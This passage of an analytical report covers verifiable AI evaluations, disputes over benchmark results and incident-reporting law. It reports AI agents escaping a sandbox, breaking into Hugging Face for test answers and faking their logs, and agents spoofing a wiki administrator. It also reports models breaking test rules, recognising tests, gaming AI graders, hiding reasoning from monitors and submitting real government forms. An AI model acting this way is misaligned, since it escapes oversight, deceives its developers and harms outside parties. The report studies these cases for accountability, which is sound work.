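Early proofs were far too slow for evaluating large models. Solberg writes that the 2024 system zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference (a single use of the model) by a 13-billion-parameter model. According to noze, a 2025 system took 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core. At that speed, proving 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take 87 days. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary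 inference.

FlashProve is much faster. Anthropic introduced it on 2 November in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The overhead per graphics chip was about 72 times that of ordinary inference, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load.

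At these speeds, generating proofs for a test of 500 questions, at 1,024 tokens each, would take about 78 minutes on one H100. The proofs would occupy 9.4 gigabytes and take almost two and a half hours to check one after another, requirements a regulator could meet.

The test would have to be simple, though. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the one the model rates most likely to come next, which is enough for a multiple-choice question with a one-letter answer. Longer answers need an optional mode that checks every token against a looser standard. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use, and that it accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. The 1,024-token limit also rules out nearly all agent evaluations, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

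Sable proves whole replies, including the sampling, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. The table compares all three systems, but each slowdown is relative to a different baseline, so the figures give only a rough idea of which system is fastest.

| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 8 billion parameters | 400 billion | about 32 billion |
| Slowdown | About 110 times | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
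| What it covers | The whole test, including scoring | One token by default | A whole reply |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes, if the enclave holds | Yes | No |
| What outsiders must trust | Chip maker, physical security, code | Cryptography, code | Cryptography, code |

Both proof systems apply to the whole-number version of a model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Solberg reports that the most likely token differed between FlashProve's version and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. The figure was 13.7% for Sable's version of one model, although Sable's versions of two other models had MMLU accuracy within 1.6 points of the originals'. A proof therefore establishes only the converted model's score, so the developer would have to deploy that version or give evidence that the original scores about the same.

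The running code also needs checking. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, but Pogorelec reports that they do not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the conversion by proving replies from models in the form companies normally serve. It is at an earlier stage, and one of its proofs took 450 seconds of graphics-chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

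### Linking the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could pass an evaluation with a cautious model and then deploy a different one. If the deployed model also runs in an enclave, a customer or regulator can check for this fairly simply, by comparing the hash in its attestations with the hash of the tested model in the evaluation's attestation.

Schnabl and colleagues' protocol checks that the model served to customers is the one that was evaluated. The enclave that serves customers first downloads the attested evaluation result. It then hashes the model that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the result. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the score. With zero-knowledge proofs, the published commitment to the weights serves the same purpose as the hash.

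Exact matching fails after any further training or compression, because either one changes the model's hash. Developers often serve compressed versions of their models and update them frequently, so they would need to repeat the evaluation or prove how one version came from another. Attestable Audits includes a step in which an enclave compresses the model and attests to the hashes from before and after. This proves which model the compressed version came from, but the two may still behave differently.

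The weights are also only part of the system people use. Song points out that customers can't verify a provider's hidden instructions or how much reasoning it allows, and both can change what a model does. Safety filters and tools also affect the system's behavior. A useful fingerprint should cover the whole configuration, with a separate hash for each part so that a changed instruction isn't mistaken for a changed model.

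Even then, the link covers only replies that come with an attestation or proof. It would not cover a developer's internal models, because those models have no customers to ask for one.

### Repeating the test, or keeping it secret

An outsider can check a developer's claimed score on a publicly sold model by running the test again. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers cannot feasibly run large models, but they can send questions to the developer's servers. If a developer truthfully claims 90%, a rerun with 200 random questions from the test would usually score between about 86% and 94%. A score of 80% would be strong evidence against the claim. A rerun of this size would not detect an exaggeration of two percentage points, and outsiders can't rerun the test on a model that the developer keeps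 internal.

An outsider who has the weights can check more. *TOPLOC* takes compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations while it answers. A checker with the same model repeats the calculations and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small differences between chips. In the paper's experiments, this method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. It takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the owner of the weights has to trust the checker with them. An evaluator that already has the weights, such as a government institute, could use this method now.

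A third party can instead write the questions, keep them secret and score the answers. The developer can't train its model on questions it hasn't seen, and the third party decides which runs to report. The third party can also publish a hash of the questions beforehand, to rule out later changes. However, the developer's servers receive the questions during the test, so each set stays secret only until its first use, unless the test runs in an enclave or the developer can be trusted to delete the questions.

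### Results that anyone can check

Some achievements can be verified without knowing how they were produced. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, but his proof ran to 129 pages and took months of work to verify.

In the computer-checked version of the proof, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so people only need to confirm that the theorem is stated correctly and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. The result would be just as certain if an anonymous stranger had produced it.

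The proof is less complete as evidence about Claude's abilities. Lean certifies the theorem but not how Alpöge and the model divided the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The same file could have come from a model working alone, or from a mathematician who used the model mainly to write out the details. Anthropic also reports that Claude produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, "working largely autonomously". Lean can confirm that proof, but the timing and the autonomy rest on the company's account. Complete transcripts, with hashes stored elsewhere during the work, would be better evidence of both.

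A finished proof also gives no information about failed attempts. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, but made progress on a related problem. Outsiders know about that attempt because the company chose to publish it. They can't tell from the successes alone how reliably the model solves such problems.

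These gaps don't matter much for some decisions. If a regulator wants to know whether a skilled person using a certain model could achieve something dangerous, one verified success is enough, whether the person or the model did most of the work. But no single result can prove that a model cannot do something, which is the claim developers most often need to support before a release.

### How far practice lags behind

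Ansari's survey *Beyond Training* (September 2026) covers the evaluation services of Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI. According to the companies' documents from May, none of the three cryptographically signed its evaluation results, so a customer could change a score before passing it to a regulator.

The survey also found that Amazon and Google both sell enclaves as infrastructure, but neither offered them through its main service for using AI models. Ansari attributes this to product decisions, not missing technology, and estimates that attested inference could be widely available in two to three years. Anthropic has published research on servers that must be verified as trustworthy before they can read users' data, but Ansari found no documentation of such a feature in Anthropic's products.

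Ansari estimated that zero-knowledge proofs were roughly five to ten years away. FlashProve appeared less than two months later and makes this look too pessimistic, at least for short multiple-choice tests. But it is still a research prototype, and Sizov (2026) writes in a Ukrainian news report that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

Signing results would be far easier. Anthropic and Google already sign their models' reasoning so that their own servers can recognise it when a customer sends it back. An evaluation service could similarly sign a score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the settings. Outsiders would still have to trust the service to run the test honestly, but signing would add almost no computation.

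## Why genuine evaluation results are still disputed

An attested score can still mislead. In 2026, companies, journalists and researchers argued over several results that nobody suspected of being forged. They mostly disagreed about the design of the test or what a high score meant.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with one harness and 70.3% with another. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries its plans from move to move in notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness uses OpenAI features that preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

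The choice of harness also changes the ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% on the standard harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, also lists a score of 97.72% for Fable, presumably with an adapted harness, and that score puts Fable behind Astra.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives more detail on the previous version of Astra, released in September. The table shows four of the six levels of reasoning effort the foundation tried.

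| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model scored 34 points higher with the adapted harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. With the standard harness, it scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize does not explain this difference.

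All these scores are genuine. ARC Prize says that the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one measures how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it. Confusion starts when people compare scores from different harnesses. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, featured the 99.9% from the adapted harness, and many people compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site made this mistake in its coverage. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score. ARC Prize has promised to label each condition clearly, but its results table lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column.

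Testers also make setup mistakes. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A setup error had given the models more starting access than the institute intended. Their safeguards were also switched off, and they faced no active defenders. The error probably doesn't overturn the finding that both models are highly capable hackers, since the network had no deliberately planted way in and both did original security research to get through it. But they might not have succeeded from the intended starting point.

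### Too little effort to draw out the ability

A low score may understate what a model can do because of how it was tested. In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so low on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

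According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That policy is reasonable for ranking models, but OpenAI has the better argument for safety decisions, because people who misuse a model will use whatever settings work best. A regulator should treat a score from a generic harness as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored only 30.2% on the same games but completed every level once Nvidia built a harness for it.

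OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the missing points. A developer has much less reason to look when a test measures a dangerous skill, because a low score makes a release easier to justify. Reports on dangerous capabilities should therefore describe how hard the testers tried to raise the score, including which tools and settings they compared and how much they spent on each attempt.

### Faulty questions and faulty grading

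SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. A model changes the code to solve each problem, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and most developers came to report scores on it. OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

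Its staff had selected 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82). In one case, the hidden tests required a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked for three.

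Those 82 problems make up 16% of the full set. A model that failed all of them but solved every other problem would score 83.6%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so there was little room for real improvement.

Because the audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, it was likely to find tests that reject good code but miss tests that accept bad code. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks to be broken, while human reviewers counted 249. Some of the tests were too strict, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The best model had passed 587 tasks (80.3%). The AI-assisted review left only 531 tasks that it did not judge broken, so the model must have passed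 at least 56 that it did.

Mistakes in the reference answers matter more as models approach the level of the experts who wrote them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 final answers right. Graders first marked several of these wrong because the human solutions contained errors. If graders recheck only the answers they marked wrong, their corrections can only raise the score, so they should also recheck some of the answers they marked right.

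### Test material in the training data

Models learn from text and code that may include a test's questions and answers. OpenAI first noticed this with SWE-bench Verified when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, edit_only, that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the software had probably gained this parameter around version 4.1.

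OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini reproduced one solution, including the exact line numbers, when given little more than the problem's identifier. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, and OpenAI also found signs that this helped them pass, but the experiment does not estimate how many points they gained.

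The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on sets of tasks that it keeps at least partly private. It is harder to judge whether questions stayed secret when the developer has a connection to the test. The research group Epoch AI curates FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished mathematics problems. When OpenAI presented its o3 model, it announced a score of just over 25% on these problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Fortune (2025) reported that the public learned only then that OpenAI had funded the collection. Funding a test does not prove that the developer trained on it, but readers need to know who paid for the questions and who could see them.

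### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Some models break a test's rules if they can't succeed within them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time.

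The 48% is a reason to check the model's successes on other tests, since some may have come from breaking the rules. The 0% could mean that Astra respects limits much better, or that it recognises this kind of test and behaves well because it is being tested. To find out which, testers would have to vary the scenario and compare the results with Astra's behaviour in ordinary use. The number of attempts also matters, because no violations in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and none in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

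A model can also learn to tailor its output to the grader, which is increasingly another AI system. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it is a good reason to have people regrade a sample of the work.

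### Whether written reasoning still counts as evidence

Investigators often look for signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.2's remark about edit_only was useful because it contained a specific fact missing from the task. But in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute still says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

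These changes weaken some inferences much more than others. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model recognised a test. Suppose also that a model which recognises a test mentions it 80% of the time, and that a model which doesn't never claims to. If the transcript contains no such remark, Bayes' rule lowers the chance to about 5%. If the model would mention it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 17%. In both cases, a remark would be conclusive. Real models may speculate about being tested when they aren't sure, so a remark from one is less conclusive. Reasoning that reveals a problem is still useful evidence, but the absence of any sign of a problem is weaker evidence than it used to be.

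Written reasoning also deserves more weight as evidence when the model needed to write it down. With the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra relied on its notes to carry plans forward. It developed a compact shorthand for positions, rules and sequences of moves, which an outsider can compare with the moves it then made. The adapted harness preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so the run that used it, which scored 99.9%, left less evidence of how the model reached its answers than the standard run, which scored 62.7%.

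### Selective reporting

Developers choose which results to publish and when to revise them. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within hours.

| Score | First version | Later the same day | By the next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
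| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |

The first and last versions imply that Astra hallucinates (makes things up) about a third as often as its predecessor, and the middle version about a fifth as often. Two Anthropic models gained points on a healthcare test, so not every change favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the setup, and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models meaningfully. An engineer at another company called late changes normal, but wanted developers to say what they had changed. Two Stanford researchers complained that Astra's system card, the technical document published with the model, omitted the number of questions in the hallucination test.

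According to a note in the announcement, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which may explain another revision. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, while the published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. The difference is trivial here because all the adapted scores were close together, but it could be several points on a noisier test.

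Omissions are harder to notice than revisions. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work that the company had promoted (EconoTimes, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether it had an innocent reason. A developer could remove this doubt by announcing before the tests which results it will publish.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

Each of these disputes would be easier to settle if the report contained the right details.

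| What to disclose | What others can then check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, harness, instructions, tools, effort level and safeguards | Whether two scores are comparable |
| Number of runs, and the rule for choosing among them | Whether the score is a typical result or the best one |
| Margin of error, and how the testers calculated it | Whether a difference could be due to chance |
| Excluded questions and unfinished runs, with reasons | Whether the exclusions favoured the model |
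| Grading method, error checks and corrections | Whether right answers lost marks or wrong ones gained them |
| Checks for memorised questions and cheating | Whether the model earned its score |
| Known setup errors, and changes since publication | Whether an old conclusion still holds |
| Who funded the test, and who could see the questions | Whether the developer had an advantage |
| Raw transcripts | Almost all of the above |

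Even small exclusions can matter. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* discloses that the group uses only the 484 of 500 problems that work on its own systems. A model that solves 400 of those 484 scores 82.6%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 80.0% to 83.2%.

The margin of error has two parts, which reports often confuse. Let n be the number of questions, k the number of runs, and p_i the model's chance of answering question i correctly. If the questions are a random sample of those that the testers could have asked, then:

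variance of the score = Var(p_i) / n + mean of p_i(1 − p_i) / (nk)

The first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from randomness in the model's answers, so extra runs reduce only the second. For the earlier model with a 50% chance of solving each of 200 questions, averaging ten runs cuts the standard deviation from 3.5 percentage points to 1.1. If a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, every run gives exactly 50%. But a different set of 200 questions could easily have given 46% or 54%, so the identical runs would make the score look more precise than it is. Astra answered 49 of 50 theoretical physics questions correctly, and the usual 95% interval for that score runs from about 89% to almost 100%.

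Transcripts are the most informative item on the list and the hardest to publish. They can expose secret test questions, and in a cybersecurity or biology test they may contain instructions for doing harm. Testers can instead show them to a few trusted outsiders and publish a hash, which lets anyone who later receives the files check that they haven't changed. Readers have to trust those outsiders, and the developer may still limit what they can report, as Anthropic did by redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

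### What a rerun can settle

Repeating a test on the same questions can settle whether a score is accurate. It could establish whether Astra's hallucination rate is nearer 2% or 4.2%, and whether the UK institute's result depends on the extra access. It also prevents the developer from choosing which run to report. In February 2026 the maintainers of SWE-bench tested current models with one simple agent. Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they were not reported by the models' developers.

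Rerunning an evaluation repeats any errors in the questions, and a model that has memorised the answers will give them again. Settling disputes over either problem requires corrected or new questions. If critics suspect that the model recognised the test, the testers need a different scenario.

Retesting cannot settle what a score means. In November 2026 Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a comparison based on tasks from its own research. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but when staff graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met that standard on any task.

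Both results could be right. Someone choosing a model for research should probably give more weight to the hand grading, because it is closer to the intended use, but that grading also depends on one organisation's tastes. If outside experts graded the same work without knowing its source, their grades would show how much those tastes matter. An employer with different work could still reasonably prefer the other model.

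The 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 caused a larger argument of the same kind. TNW reports that OpenAI used it to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It could therefore reject the claim in September without appearing to have changed its standard in response to the result.

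## Reporting incidents and corroborating the reports

Testers can decide in advance what an evaluation will record and who will see the results. Incidents are unplanned, however, so outsiders hear of one only if somebody notices it and then chooses, or has a duty, to tell them. Legal duties to report incidents contributed little to public knowledge of them in 2026. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, observes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

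### From discovery to disclosure

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the operator found it | When the affected party heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October |
| Anthropic model files visa forms on a live government site | May and August | Late September | 8 October |
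| Agents in a UK government test act on the live internet | 25–28 July | By 5 August | By 5 August |

The last case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which was by far the quickest. AISI had only 122 evaluation attempts to review, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, so the difference in detection time is not surprising. But the number of runs does not explain why OpenAI then took another 29 days to write to Services Australia.

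Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer discovers an incident, so they can shorten only the delay after discovery, and they never start for a developer that doesn't search its transcripts. A deadline would have made little difference in the Philadelphia case. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months, and most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

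Some incidents become public only when a third party exposes them. In May, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. They imitated an administrator's username by swapping one letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The story came out in September, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about it for months.

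### What the laws require

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union impose reporting duties on frontier developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises California's SB 53 and the Code of Practice that explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

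| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations | Those with a model deployed in the EU and trained with at least 10^25 |
| Events to report | Four categories of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
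| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Content | Little more than the date and a brief summary | Chain of events, root causes and corrective measures, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Authorities can share information with non-EU governments under confidentiality agreements |
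| Means of following up | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Requests for information and for access to test the model |

According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. An incident outside one definition is therefore outside all three. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Kodama and Chen write that it also requires more detailed safety frameworks but is otherwise quite similar to California's law.

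Arnold and Llerena think the state reports contain too little to act on. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. A European report should include at least some of this, since it has to cover causes and the chain of events. To get such answers, Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to have the power to write detailed rules and to investigate.

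California's penalty is also small. It applies to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Few people learn what a Californian incident report contains. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and will send the governor and legislature an anonymised summary once a year. Arnold and Llerena also object that some states limit what agencies can share from companies' assessments of internal AI use. They argue that evidence relevant to national security is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

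These laws require the model's developer to report incidents. An outside firm or government institute running the model has the logs but no duty to report under *SB 53*, although the law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the findings of a meeting with over 400 participants, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify.

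### The Hugging Face breach and the four categories

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. They had exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access, then broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

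Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against the four categories in the state laws.

| Category of critical safety incident | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury | No |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No |
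| A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Arguable |

To fall into the fourth category, the breach had to meet all of its further conditions. The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. This was unclear in July, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions but might only have been using every available means to finish the task. The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably met this condition, because OpenAI meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

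Finally, the incident must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". They consider this the hardest condition to meet. The breach injured no one and caused only limited financial harm. Autonomous hacking ability makes worse events possible, but so do most improvements in AI models.

California officials concluded that the company had no duty to report the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At the end of August, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which considerably strengthens the evidence of deception.

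That order of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law. A developer cannot tell whether it has to report until it knows whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased, but officials need reports to find this out. Early public accounts differed even on how many models were involved. Arnold and Llerena wrote of two, while KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gave three, citing Bloomberg.

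A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair answer for a stolen laptop or a phishing email, but much less convincing for an agent that escapes its developer's controls and attacks another company, which is close to the kind of event that led legislators to write the law.

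Confidentiality makes it hard to judge how well the law works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If the public hears of no reports, there may have been no reportable incidents, developers may have ignored the law, or the agency may have received reports that it keeps confidential.

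OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI. The Code does not require proof of injury or deception for an event to count as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a developer can decide more quickly whether an event qualifies. However, GovAI notes that EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor the routine sharing of lessons with other developers. Rival companies could therefore go on testing their agents in sandboxes with the same weakness, and those agents could also attack Hugging Face.

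### The White House demand

Federal officials took a harder line in October, after Anthropic told them about the visa forms and other incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published a statement from the Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's new AI task force. The task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that the process was "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

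The demand has little visible legal basis. The task force cited a memorandum of understanding with frontier developers, not a statute, and specified no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called the accord, which AI chief executives signed in September, "morally binding". Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as nonbinding. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October.

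The next day, NIST and two other agencies published the voluntary practices described earlier, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". Within a week, the government had told developers contradictory things about whether reporting was optional.

Developers may comply anyway, because the task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon undersecretary, whose agencies can create problems for a technology company. But without a legal definition, neither side knows exactly what compliance means. "Immediately" could mean within an hour of an engineer seeing something odd, or after an internal review ends. Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms about one to two weeks after finding them. This may well have met California's 15-day limit, had it applied, but the task force responded with a warning about "delayed notification".

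Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael is responsible for building a channel through which developers can warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. A law could give such a channel a firmer legal basis. In July, Senator Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents.

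The independence of the recipients matters too. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISSI, helped write the federal guidance. It is formally independent, but according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. If developers or the public suspect that politics will influence what happens to a report, they have less reason to send one or to believe the conclusions.

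### Checking a report against somebody else's records

A regulator that receives a report usually can't see the developer's logs, but it can often find another party that recorded the same event and compare the two accounts.

The visa case shows how the records can complement each other. Hoefer writes that Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, and that when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. A department official counted 19 applications in August and one in May, and said that staff had processed none of them and no system had been compromised. The department can count the forms it received, but only Anthropic's transcripts can show what the model was told to do and whether the practice page failed.

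That difference affects how serious the incident looks. The task force called it "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems. Twenty forms in a database prove that the use was unauthorised. "Fraudulent" suggests an intent to deceive, and the only evidence about intent is in the transcripts. Anthropic's public report confirmed several incidents without going into detail about the government agencies involved, so the public knows the exact count because of the State Department.

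A second set of records is most valuable when it would not fail in the same way as the first. Suppose OpenAI's review of the Medicare breach and Services Australia's check of its own servers each had a 20% chance of missing any access to patient files. If the checks were independent, the chance of both missing it would be 4%. If the agency only reread the transcripts OpenAI had selected, that chance could be as high as 20%, because both would miss anything the transcripts left out.

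The Medicare case also shows that a duty to tell a regulator does not necessarily help the victim. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August. A report would have been due by 15 August under New York's 72-hour limit, by 17 August under the EU's five-day limit, and by 27 August under California's limit. But the breach probably fell below the state thresholds, and reporting it to an office in California would not have alerted Services Australia to check its servers. The federal guidance separates contacting affected parties from notifying the government, which seems right.

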